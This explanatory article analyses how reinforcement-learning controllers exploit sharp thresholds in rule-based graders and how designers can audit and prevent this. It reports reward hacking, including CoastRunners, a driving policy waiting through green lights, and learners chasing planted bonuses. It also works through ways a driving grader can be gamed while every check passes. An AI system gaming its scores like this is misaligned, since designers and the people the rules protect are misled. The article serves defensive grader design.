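# How continuous-control learners exploit thresholds in rule-based graders, and how to design graders against it

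## Learners, graders and sharp cutoffs

A rule-based grader scores behaviour by checking it against fixed rules, such as whether a car kept below the speed limit, a room stayed above 20 °C, or a robot arm kept clear of the table. Engineers use these graders to train machine-learning systems and to compare them afterwards. Many of the rules have a sharp cutoff and give the same score for barely passing as for passing comfortably. A system that gains something by moving toward the cutoff, such as a shorter trip or a smaller heating bill, therefore has an incentive to stop just inside it. Whether this is good engineering or defeats the rule's purpose depends on what the cutoff represents.

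### Learning from a score

The systems in question mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes the basic loop. At each time step the learner observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single drive. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

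G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Because outcomes depend partly on chance, training increases the average return over many episodes. Nobody shows the learner the right action, so it has to learn from rewards alone, and these can be misleading in the short run. For example, a drone with a low battery gets the highest immediate reward by hovering over a crowd of users, but a higher total reward by leaving to recharge.

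A continuous-control learner chooses real-valued actions, such as a torque, a velocity or a heating power. A controller with five fixed speed settings can get only as close to a 50 km/h limit as its nearest setting, while one that sets speed as a real number can get as close as its sensors and motors permit. Each small step closer can bring a small gain for training to follow.

The reward comes from the grader, a separate piece of software with its own measurements and errors. In NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, for example, the planner submits a four-second plan as eight waypoints, as *FlowR2A* (2026) describes it. A simulator then steers a model car along the plan and records 41 states, a tenth of a second apart. The grader applies its rules to those states, not to the plan itself. Gaps between neighbouring polygons on the road map sometimes make the area check report a violation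 that never happened.

The same grader may be used for both training and evaluation, or the two may differ. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner on their own reward and then tested it on the official score of nuPlan, a driving simulator. A second version, whose reward copied the trade-offs in the official score, scored higher (93.87 against 91.25 out of 100), though it also had twice the training data.

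### Jump, kink and gate

A rule is *crisp* when its verdict changes abruptly at one value of the measured quantity, the *threshold*, and is constant on either side. *Slack* is how far a passing value is from the threshold. Designers can use a crisp verdict in a score in several ways, and the training reward of Jaeger and colleagues includes three. At each time step, the reward is the percentage of the route their planner covered in that step, multiplied by a series of penalty factors, where a factor of 1 means no penalty.

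The grader forecasts every road user one second ahead at constant speed. If the car's outline would overlap another's, the time-to-collision factor drops from 1 to 0.5, with no values in between. In CARLA, one of the two simulators they used, the factor stays at 0.5 for the next 500 simulator steps, even if the predicted overlap is brief. Their comfort factor drops in smaller jumps. It checks six limits on quantities such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and subtracts 1/12 for each one broken.

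Speeding produces a **kink**. The factor is 1 up to the speed limit, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 8 km/h over. The verdict still changes to "speeding" at the limit, but the score only changes slope there, without dropping. Under a 30 km/h limit, a car doing 31 covers a thirtieth more road in each step but loses an eighth of its reward, so on this factor alone the small excess is not worthwhile.

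A **gate** multiplies the score by zero when the car breaks a rule. If the car drives on the pavement or in the oncoming lanes, for example, that step earns nothing, however well the car does otherwise. Some gates act on a whole drive. In NAVSIM, a single corner of the car outside the drivable area, at any of the 41 recorded instants, sets the score for the scene to zero. *Driving on Registers* (2026) contrasts these multiplied terms, which no amount of progress can offset, with the added terms in the same score, which let a planner give up some comfort for progress.

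Jumps, kinks and gates penalize failure differently, but all of them are flat on the passing side. Extra slack earns nothing there, so the other terms of the score determine where in the passing region the learner ends up. The cutoff is harmless unless those terms reward moving toward the threshold. If they do, the standard measure of that incentive is the shadow price, which is how much the score would improve if the threshold were relaxed by one unit.

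### When working at the limit is correct

Designers often want a learner to work at a limit. A racing car, for example, is slow if it keeps plenty of grip in reserve. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a racing policy whose constraints are based partly on the slip angle at which, in a tyre model, the rear tyres produce the most sideways force. The constraints keep the car controllable while it "pursues limit performance".

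Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this point in general form in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner maximizes expected reward subject to a cap on expected cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cap, then every best policy within the cap has an expected cost exactly equal to it. To see why, suppose a best permitted policy had an expected cost below the cap. It could then be blended with a small share of a policy that earns more reward but exceeds the cap. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of how often each state and action occurs, so blending these frequencies would give a policy that earns more than the first and, if the share is small enough, stays within the cap. This contradicts the assumption that the first policy was the best one permitted.

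On this view, a policy that leaves budget unused misses a chance to earn more reward, at least where reward and cost rise together. Fan and colleagues' training method raises cost toward the cap whenever the policy is below it. The theorem covers only finitely many states and actions, so grader designers cannot assume it applies to a continuous controller. It also takes the cap as given, and no optimization theorem can show whether the cap is set where harm begins.

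Sometimes the cap does sit at the cutoff. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) includes a braking task in which a car approaches a fixed obstacle and a negative distance means a collision. In a simulation with exact positions, stopping a centimetre short does no more damage than stopping a metre short.

Using the full allowed range is legitimate in that example because harm begins exactly at the limit and nothing is uncertain. If either condition fails, the same behaviour can become gaming. When the measured quantity is only a proxy for the one that matters, a learner can keep the proxy within its limit while the real quantity goes wrong. When measurement or execution is noisy, a controller that aims exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions. When harm starts rising before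 the limit, moving closer to the limit does damage that the score does not record.

An auditor can check whether the thing the rule protects gets worse as slack shrinks while the verdict stays at "pass". If it does, and the score rises, the behaviour is *threshold gaming*. The term doesn't imply intent, because repeated small adjustments toward a higher score can be enough to lead a policy to this behaviour.

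### Three cases

**A legal speed limit** fails the test for more than one reason. The UK government's page *Speed limits* calls the limit an absolute maximum and warns that driving at it is not safe in all conditions. According to THINK!, the UK road-safety campaign, speed contributes to around one in four fatal collisions, including those where drivers were within the limit but too fast for the road conditions. Harm also rises smoothly with speed. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* reports that fatal crash risk rises 4% for every 1% rise in the mean speed of traffic. If the same were true of a single car, going from 45 to 50 km/h in a 50 zone would raise the risk by roughly half, though both speeds are legal. The limit may also be too high, since the World Bank's *Guide for Safe Speeds* finds that limits around the world often exceed the recommended safe speeds.

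So a planner that holds 50 km/h through fog because 50 is the limit is gaming the rule. Driving at the limit on a dry, empty road is less clearly gaming, because officials weigh safety against travel time when they set limits, and the driver is taking a risk they accepted. The World Bank guide disputes how they weigh the two, because faster traffic barely shortens journeys, but that is an objection to the limit rather than to the driver's behaviour.

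**A comfort band in a heated room** may or may not be open to exploitation. Suppose the winter band is 20 to 24 °C (illustrative figures) and the controller is penalised for using heat. It will tend to hold the room near 20. If the occupants are equally content anywhere in the band, this is the saving the owner hoped for. If their comfort fades gradually below 22, the controller is trading comfort for energy savings at a rate nobody chose. Sensor placement matters too, because a thermometer on a warm inner wall can read 20 while the desk by the window is at 18. The designer has to find out how the band was set before judging whether the controller is exploiting it.

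Comfort cutoffs in driving graders can be only loosely related to what people find comfortable. *iPad* (2025) lists the NAVSIM cutoff for jerk as 8.37 m/s³. The nuPlan simulator uses the same bound, which its makers took from recorded human driving. For CARLA, which has no human recordings, Jaeger and colleagues deliberately set a loose bound of 30 m/s³ so that the learner could comply. They note that comfort is subjective and that the bounds need tuning. A bound can also be too loose to have much effect. *FlowR2A* reports that the comfort rule in the first version of NAVSIM passes almost every trajectory.

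**A time-to-collision rule** is the clearest proxy of the three. NAVSIM projects the car forward for one second at constant speed and heading, and gives 0 if the projected car has an at-fault collision and 1 otherwise. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 21 metres ahead passes, but braking at 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The rule will fail the car a moment later, when braking can no longer prevent the crash. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the gap needed to pass a one-second rule grows only in proportion to speed. At this braking strength, the rule therefore detects the danger too late for the car to stop at any speed above about 58 km/h.

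A separate collision rule would catch that crash, but tailgating can escape both rules. Under the forecast that Jaeger and colleagues use, a car one metre behind a lorry on a straight road, at the same speed, never overlaps it and keeps full marks as long as the lorry does not brake. These examples are deductions from the definitions, not observations of a trained planner, but the pressure towards such driving is real. *FlowR2A* presents a planner that accepts a target score as an input. When its designers raised the target from 0.95 to 1.00, the progress score rose from 85.1 to 88.4 and the time-to-collision score fell from 95.6 to 92.6.

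### Reward hacking and thin margins

Threshold gaming is one kind of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They separate flaws in the score from loopholes in the training environment, and threshold gaming exploits flaws in the score. A well-known case among their 26 anecdotes is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a learner circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent above human players while going the wrong way and catching fire. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) frames the same problem as a gap between a proxy objective, which the learner optimizes, and the designer's true objective. Goodhart's law summarizes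 the problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In driving, Jaeger and colleagues tested an older reward function that rewarded the car for standing still at red lights, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green for the next red. Threshold gaming is harder to spot than either of these behaviors because a car that stays just inside every limit appears to be driving lawfully, whereas the boat's failure is obvious on video.

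Dharna and colleagues also argue that agents that maximize expected reward find solutions with a higher average reward that "leave little margin for adverse outcomes", whereas human experts often give more weight to the worst case. One of their examples is Libratus, a poker program that sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100 or 200. Another is Diplodocus, which plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. It opened as Germany with a navy that was of little use in defence and relied on France not to attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who competed against it, suspected that copying the approach would improve an experienced player's average results, but he still disliked the thought of throwing away a good game. Neither game has a grader with a numerical cutoff, so the resemblance to a car at a speed limit is an analogy, but the arithmetic of averages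 applies to both. Suppose that running closer to a limit raises the return by 2 percent in every episode that ends well, and loses everything in one episode out of a hundred. The average return is then 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times that of the cautious policy, so training on average return will favour running closer to the limit.

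## Predicting where the learner will settle

Before training a learner, a designer can often work out where it will settle, because the best behaviour under a limit must satisfy a few known conditions. These conditions assume a perfect optimizer and a machine that does exactly what the policy commands. Neither exists, but the designer can calculate much of the effect of noise and imperfect training.

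### When the best behaviour lies on the limit

Suppose a learner chooses behaviour x to maximize a score f(x), and a rule requires the graded quantity g(x) to stay at or below c. For the moment, treat the rule as a hard limit that the learner cannot break. If f and g are smooth, then apart from some degenerate cases the best permitted x satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which use one extra number, λ (the symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to x):

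∇f(x) = λ∇g(x)

g(x) ≤ c

λ ≥ 0

λ · (c − g(x)) = 0

In words, only small changes that raise the graded quantity would still raise the score, and λ is the gain in score per unit of that quantity. The behaviour has to pass the rule, and λ cannot be negative. The last line, known as *complementary slackness*, means that λ or the slack, c − g(x), must be zero because their product is zero.

If the shadow price λ is positive, the optimum lies exactly on the limit, with no slack. If the optimum leaves some slack, λ is zero and loosening the limit slightly would change nothing. The shadow price can also be zero on the limit, if the learner would have chosen that behaviour without the limit. A score with several peaks can satisfy the conditions at several points, and only one of them has to be the best.

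Process engineers call a limit *active* when a plant runs most economically exactly at that limit. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a cow barn with one fan, which normally runs at half speed. Carbon dioxide has to stay below 1,000 ppm and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On most days half speed satisfies all three limits and none is active. With too many cows, carbon dioxide rises to 1,000 ppm and the controller speeds up the fan to hold it there. On a cold day it slows the fan to hold 5 °C. A learner should likewise cluster at a grader's threshold only when that threshold is active. A learner that is rewarded for driving fast would gain from a higher speed limit on an open road but not in a traffic jam, so an auditor who pools data from the two will underestimate how strongly it clusters at the limit on open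 roads.

Engineers can also measure a shadow price. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) measures one for comfort in simulated commercial buildings. The controller predicts each zone's temperature five minutes ahead and picks the lowest-cost settings that keep it within a comfort band, and these settings lie on the boundary of the permitted set. When the controller was allowed to give up more comfort for savings, comfort loss rose by about 1.47 units per thousand time steps, while the weighted cost of energy and carbon fell by 0.22. Each unit of comfort given up therefore saved about 0.15 units of cost. The official score weights comfort at 0.6, roughly four times that, so the trade makes the score worse. The shadow price varied with the building and the climate, so a figure from one site is a poor guide to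 another.

### A vehicle and a speed limit

The simplest case is a vehicle that earns x points for driving at speed x. Its top speed is 15 and the speed limit is 10, in arbitrary units. If the speed limit is hard, the vehicle drives at 10. The shadow price of the speed limit is 1, because raising it to 11 would earn one more point. The top speed is also a constraint, but when the vehicle drives at 10 it has a slack of 5 and a shadow price of zero, so a faster engine would earn no extra points.

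*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, poses the same problem to simulated robots. The robots earn reward for moving faster and incur a cost of 1 whenever their speed exceeds a limit. For these tasks, *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) sets the limit at half the maximum speed a learner reached after a million steps of training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method, so the limit is almost certain to be active.

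Most graders penalize violations instead of preventing them. Suppose that exceeding 10 incurs a fixed penalty P. The best speed within the limit is 10, which earns 10 points, and the best speed above it is 15, which earns 15 − P. If P is above 5, the vehicle stays at 10. If P is below 5, it drives at 15; with P = 3, for example, it earns 12. No value of P makes 11 or 12 the best speed, because the penalty does not grow beyond the limit. A penalty that grows with the excess holds the vehicle at the limit once the penalty's rate exceeds the shadow price. With a fixed penalty that is even slightly too small, the vehicle drives at 15 instead of clustering near the limit.

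### How noise moves the optimum

Now suppose that the vehicle does not hold its intended speed exactly. Its actual speed is x plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The expected score is

J(x) = x − P · Φ((x − 10)/s),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Driving slightly faster earns 1 point per unit of speed. It also raises the expected penalty, at a rate of P/s times the height of the bell curve at that point. The two balance at a speed m standard deviations below the limit:

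x = 10 − m·s, with m = √(2 ln(P / (s√(2π))))

| Noise s | Penalty P | m | Best speed | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.35 | 8.82 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2.63 | 8.68 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.96 | 9.70 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 3.19 | 9.68 | 0.07% |

A more precise controller moves closer to the limit. When the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at P = 20, the slack shrinks from 1.18 to 0.30. Violations also become rarer, so an auditor who only counts violations will record an improvement. If harm begins exactly at 10, it is one. If harm starts rising at 9, the better controller is the more dangerous of the two. (The pattern holds as long as m is above 1, which means a violation rate below 16 percent. A controller noisier than that loses so much speed by backing away that it stops doing so.)

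Process engineers rely on the same effect. Skogestad recommends setting a plant's production rate at its bottleneck, so that the controller can hold the bottleneck tightly with the least "back-off", or distance from the limit. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes an antibody production process whose best operating point, 35 percent of a certain sugar structure, is also the lower limit. Disturbances therefore cause repeated violations, and the best distance from the limit minimizes the combined loss from violating it and from operating away from the optimum. Grader designers can build such a distance into the rule as a margin scaled to the noise.

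Because P appears inside a logarithm, doubling it from 20 to 40 at s = 0.5 lowers the vehicle's speed by only 0.14, though it halves the violations. If each unit of speed earns λ points instead of 1, P/λ replaces P in the formula, so raising the reward for speed has the same effect on the vehicle's speed as cutting the penalty. Noise also raises the penalty needed to deter speeding. At s = 0.5, driving at 15 scores better until P reaches about 6.1, compared with 5 for a perfect controller.

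The best speed also depends on the number of checks. Suppose the grader checks the speed 100 times per drive, the errors are independent, and a single failed check triggers the full penalty of 20. At s = 0.5, the best speed is then 8.08 instead of 8.82. Errors in real vehicles persist from one moment to the next, so the true figure would lie between the two. All these numbers come from a model with normally distributed errors, and a machine that occasionally makes very large errors would need its own calculation.

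### How training detects a cutoff

The formula gives the best speed, but a learner has to find that speed, and most learners search by following slopes. A crisp penalty has no useful slope because it is flat on both sides of the cutoff and jumps at the cutoff.

Whether training can detect the jump depends on how it estimates slopes. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods. A *first-order* estimate differentiates the simulator's equations at each sampled action and averages the results. A *zeroth-order* estimate tries randomly perturbed actions, compares their scores and shifts the policy toward the better ones. On a plain step from 0 to 1, every first-order sample has a slope of exactly zero, so the average is also zero, and the lack of variation between samples hides the error. Zeroth-order samples fall on both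 sides of the step and receive different scores, so the estimate detects the jump. Averaged over the noise, the step becomes a smooth ramp whose slope is a bell curve centred on the cutoff. First-order estimates usually vary less from sample to sample, as *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) points out, which makes them tempting despite the bias.

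For the vehicle, the difference is drastic. A first-order learner gets a slope of 1 from the speed term and 0 from the penalty at every sample, so it accelerates to 15 however large P is. Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp would not help much, because few samples land on the ramp. A zeroth-order learner with P = 20 and noise of 0.5 works with these slopes:

| Intended speed | Chance of exceeding 10 | Slope of the expected score |
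|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 1 in a billion | +1.00 |
| 8 | 0.003% | +0.99 |
| 8.82 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 9.5 | 16% | −8.7 |
| 10 | 50% | −15.0 |
| 11 | 98% | −1.2 |
| 11.18 | 99% | 0 |
| 12 | 99.997% | +0.99 |

Below a speed of about 8, the rule has almost no effect on the learner, which accelerates at the full rate. Even at a speed of 8, a batch of 1,000 trial runs has only a 3 percent chance of containing a violation. The slope then reverses within less than one unit of speed. Suh and colleagues illustrate the result with a ball that strikes a pivoting bar. Following the slope to transfer more momentum eventually makes the ball miss the bar, which incurs a large penalty, but noise creates an optimum inside the safe region where the learner can settle.

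Above the cutoff, the slope turns positive again at 11.18. A learner that starts training at 12 gets almost no information about the cutoff below it, so it accelerates to 15 and scores −5 points, although 8.82 would earn it 8.64 on average. With P = 3, the opposite error is possible. Driving at 15 earns 12 points, but a learner that starts slowly reaches the negative slope first and settles at 9.34, for about 9.1 points. It will appear to respect the limit until a later run, with more exploration or a different starting point, reaches the higher score. Two runs under the same grader can therefore settle at different speeds, so one compliant run does not show that the penalty is large enough.

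The noise consists of *execution noise*, which comes from the machine and its surroundings and remains after training, and *exploration noise*, which the training method adds so that the learner tries different actions. Engineers usually switch off exploration noise at deployment. If a method such as PPO trains the vehicle with exploration noise of 0.5, the policy learns to aim at about 8.8. It keeps aiming there after engineers remove the noise, even if the machine is accurate enough to make 9.70 the best speed. Some of the slack an auditor measures may therefore be left over from training, and more training with less noise will remove it.

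Many methods let the learner adjust its own exploration noise. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) proves for a single state that if training adjusts both the average action and the noise, it can settle at a strict local maximum only when the noise has shrunk to zero. Reducing noise also helps the vehicle, since each unit removed raises its best expected score by m points. As the noise shrinks during training, the vehicle's speed should rise gradually toward the limit. Designers sometimes slow this down by adding a small reward for randomness.

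Noise helps a learner only within a range. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, using four noise levels. It learned at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005, where the noise smoothed too little of a very jagged score, and at 5, where it smoothed the solution away. In another test, they started a simulated drone at the optimal policy. The peak was narrower than the noise, so the drone's score collapsed after one round of training and never recovered. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which action noise lets an optimizer probe past flat stretches and sharp transitions, but more noise moves the problem further from the original. Too much noise can erase a narrow passing region. If the region extends only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation either side of its centre,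 a learner that aims at the exact centre passes 8 percent of the time.

The formula fits some learners poorly. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return from any action, then moves the policy up the critic's slope. The critic scores the action without exploration noise, so exploration reveals where the cutoff is but adds no slack. The critic is trained only to estimate returns accurately, so its slopes can still be wrong. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, tested DDPG on a single-state task that gave a reward of 1 at each step for actions in a narrow band around 0.5 and nothing elsewhere. The critic developed irregular bumps across the whole range of actions. A DDPG learner may therefore settle at an edge that exists only in its critic, away from the grader's actual cutoff. Na and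 Lee's version, which averages the critic over random perturbations, scored higher than DDPG on six of seven standard control tasks with rewards cut into steps, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. With ordinary smooth rewards, it scored lower on five of the seven.

### Bonuses that training finds by accident

A learner easily finds a speed limit because the reward for speed pushes it toward that limit. If no other part of the score rewards movement toward a cutoff, a learner may train for a long time without discovering it, no matter how much crossing it would raise the score.

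Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* by planting bonuses in three simulated control tasks. The learner was TD3, a successor to DDPG. In the first task, a robot arm has to reach a target that moves to a random position at the start of each 50-step episode. The arm earned an extra 50 points if its tip stayed within one small, fixed region for 15 consecutive steps, which random movements almost never achieve. TD3 consistently found the bonus when an episode's target happened to fall inside the region, because the arm then went there to reach the target and stayed.

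The other two bonuses imitate faulty sensors. A four-legged robot received a bonus of ten times its contact force, or at least 4,000 points, whenever that force exceeded 400 and its forward speed exceeded 3.5. A two-legged runner received a bonus whenever the front of its body dropped below a set height while its speed exceeded 6. Random exploration rarely meets both conditions in either task. But the normal reward in both tasks is for running faster, so a learner reaches the speed cutoff as it improves at the intended task. A weak learner may pass an audit because it is too slow to trigger the fault.

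Opryshko and colleagues ran each of three tasks ten times and measured performance without counting the bonus. In every task, TD3 pursued the bonus at the expense of the task itself. With the four-legged robot, it did worse than a learner trained on the correct reward, possibly because gaits that hit the ground hard are unstable. Their remedy forecasts how each new experience would change the policy and discards experiences that appear harmful. This brought performance close to that of the learner trained on the correct reward.

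These were bonuses for entering a region, whereas most rules penalize leaving one, but in both cases the score jumps at the cutoff and is flat on either side. To predict whether a learner will find a cutoff, a designer can ask whether the rest of the score, or ordinary competence at the task, will bring the learner within a few standard deviations of it.

### Thresholds and actuator limits

Learned controllers' actions often cluster at the physical limits of their motors rather than near a grader's threshold. Control engineers call switching between full power in opposite directions *bang-bang* control. It can arise without any rule in the grader, so an auditor who finds actions clustered at an extreme should not mistake it for threshold gaming.

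*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde et al., 2021) explains why learners often settle at the extremes of their action range. Suppose an action a can range from −1 to 1 and affects the system's motion in proportion to its size, and let k be the value of one unit of a in the current state. Without a penalty on actions, the best action maximizes k·a, which is linear in a, so it is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of k. If the penalty is |a|, the best action is zero when k lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise (bang-off-bang control). If the penalty is a², the best action is k/2 until it reaches the motor's limit. With k = 0.6, for example, the best action is 1 without a penalty, 0 with the absolute penalty and 0.3 with the quadratic one. The derivation assumes continuous time and no randomness, but the experiments agree with it. Learners free to choose any value mostly ended up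 at the extremes on tasks such as walking and running, and restricting them to the two extremes generally did little harm across four training methods.

The same thing happens on real hardware. Sababha and Daqaq (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations*, used PPO to spin two cylinders in a water channel so that the current would not shake them. The reward depended only on vibration and did not penalize motor use. Early in training, the motor commands were spread across the range from −1 to 1. By the end, they alternated almost exclusively between the two limits, and vibration had fallen by 96 percent in one cylinder and 94 percent in the other.

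How often a policy hits its limits also depends on the training method. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of action components that exceeded 95 percent of the permitted range. In a maze task with a simulated humanoid, the share was 0.7 percent for one method and 92.3 percent for another. Reaching the limit is seldom the hard part. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), a standard learner on a task suited to bang-bang control used up to about 97 percent of the range, and its remaining errors came from switching at the wrong moment.

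Under the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a motor's limit and a grader's limit are both constraints, and either can be active. In the speed example, the vehicle settles at the grader's threshold of 10 if P is large and at its own top speed of 15 if P is small. Chen and colleagues' heating problem has the same structure. For a given airflow, the cheapest heat output is always one of four values: off, full power, or the output that brings the room exactly to the lower or upper edge of the comfort band. An auditor can tell which kind of limit is causing values to cluster by moving the grader's threshold and retraining, since only clustering caused by the grader's rule will move with it. Both kinds of clustering can also occur together. For example, a vehicle can hold its speed just under 10 by alternating between full throttle and full braking, so the auditor has to check the graded quantity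 as well as the actions.

Penalizing actions weakens both kinds of clustering, but not equally. A quadratic penalty makes a motor use intermediate power whenever the value of pushing is moderate. At a grader's threshold, the same penalty only lowers the shadow price, and the vehicle keeps driving at the limit until that price reaches zero. If driving at speed x incurs an energy penalty of x²/40, the shadow price of the limit falls from 1 to 0.5, and an accurate vehicle still drives at 10 if the speeding penalty is sufficient. The speeding penalty needed to keep it there falls from 5 to just under 1.9, because speeding has become less profitable. If the energy penalty rises to x²/16, the best speed drops to 8, which is below the limit, so the limit no longer matters.

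Seyde and colleagues found that action penalties made a simulated four-legged robot's movements smoother and its gait only slightly more robust, but could lower its score on the original task. The harm was greater on tasks with rare rewards, where learners that could choose small or zero actions avoided the penalty by hardly moving, never found the reward, and finished with a return near zero.

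## Measuring whether behaviour clusters at a threshold

An auditor can calculate where a learner should settle, but training may stop early or never find the cutoff, so the auditor also has to examine the learner's behaviour. The audit has six steps: log the graded quantity, plot the slack, compare it with the slack of a system not trained on the score, test for a break at the cutoff, move the cutoff to see whether the cluster moves with it, and re-score the same behaviour with a continuous measure. Most of these steps need only logs. Moving the cutoff usually needs a new training run, but it gives the best evidence that the rule caused the pattern.

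### Logging and plotting slack

To measure clustering, the auditor needs the number that the grader compares with the cutoff, because a log of passes and failures doesn't show how close each episode came to it. Under a braking limit of 4.05 m/s², a car that never brakes harder than 1 m/s² and a car that brakes at 4 m/s² on every drive have identical pass/fail records. The number should be recorded after any smoothing the grader applies, since readings from a separate sensor may put borderline episodes on the wrong side of the cutoff. When a rule fails a whole episode for one bad instant, as many do, the relevant slack is the smallest in the episode, so each episode contributes one value.

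A histogram of slack should show failures as negative values and have a bin edge at zero. A bin that straddles the cutoff mixes passes with failures and can hide a sharp break.

Behaviour clusters at a threshold when the same system would produce less of it there without the threshold. The histogram alone cannot show this, because vans in a town might mostly drive at 45 to 50 km/h to match the traffic. The best reference is the same learner trained with the rule removed from the score. If retraining takes too much time or compute, the auditor can use a policy trained only to imitate human drivers, or the human recordings themselves, on the same scenes. But people also respond to speed limits, so a human reference may contain a cluster too and make the learner's cluster look smaller.

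### Testing for a break at the cutoff

Suppose 180 episodes fall in the bin just inside the cutoff and 20 in the bin of equal width just outside. If the cutoff has no effect and the bins are narrow, each of these 200 episodes had about an even chance of landing on either side. The expected count inside is then 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1, so

z = (180 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 11.3

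Chance would produce a z above 3 about once in 700 audits, and one of 11 practically never.

The calculation assumes that the 200 observations are independent. Suppose the auditor had counted time steps instead of episodes, and the 200 steps came from ten drives that each spent 20 steps on one side of the threshold. There would be only ten independent observations, nine inside and one outside, and z would fall to 2.5.

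It also assumes that the density (how thickly the values lie) is roughly constant across the two bins. This assumption fails for the vehicle in the speed example, which aims at 8.82 with noise of 0.5. In 10,000 drives, about 223 speeds would fall between 9.75 and 10 and about 70 between 10 and 10.25. An even-split test gives a z of 8.9, although the bell curve has no break at 10. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer observations.

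Economists have a test that allows for the slope. They often study a programme, such as a scholarship, by comparing people just above and just below its qualifying score. The comparison is fair only if people cannot choose their side of the cutoff. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2008, proposed checking this by looking for a jump in the density of the score. The test has two steps. It first builds a fine histogram in which no bin straddles the cutoff. It then fits straight lines to the bin heights on each side separately, giving the most weight to the nearest bins, and extends both lines to the cutoff. The estimate is the log difference between the two heights:

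θ = ln(height just inside) − ln(height just outside)

A θ of zero means no break, and a density nine times as high inside as outside gives a θ of about 2.2. The approximate standard error is

√[ (24/5) × (1/(n·h)) × (1/height inside + 1/height outside) ]

where n is the number of observations and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which observations count. The bin width hardly matters if the bandwidth is more than ten times as large, but the bandwidth itself does. A wide one averages over curvature in the density, while a narrow one leaves little data. In McCrary's simulations, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 4 to 7 percent of the time, even with 1,000 observations.

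McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In contested elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, the density of the Democratic candidate's margin showed no break at zero, as expected when thousands of voters cannot coordinate. But votes on bills within the House showed a strong break at the passing mark. Members trade votes and their choices are public, so leaders can put forward bills they expect to pass narrowly.

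McCrary distinguishes complete control of the measured quantity from partial control, where luck also plays a part and the density usually stays smooth. A learner with noticeable execution noise has only partial control, so the density test can miss its clustering. The vehicle aiming at 8.82, for example, would pass a correctly conducted test even though only the rule keeps it from driving at 15. For noisy controllers, the comparison with a reference system and the moved cutoff are better evidence.

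The density test also assumes that any manipulation shifts the quantity in only one direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark exams that decide who attends summer school. If they fail some students who would benefit and pass an equal number who would not, the two shifts cancel and the density stays smooth. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that, without a condition like this, the test is not a valid check for harmful manipulation, and warns that a hidden second cutoff near the first can also make its result misleading. Graders usually satisfy the one-direction condition because a learner seldom gains by failing. Hidden cutoffs are a more realistic concern where several rules limit related quantities, such as speed and stopping distance.

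*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that failing to find a break means only that the data contain no statistical evidence of one. With few episodes near the cutoff, the test can miss even a large break.

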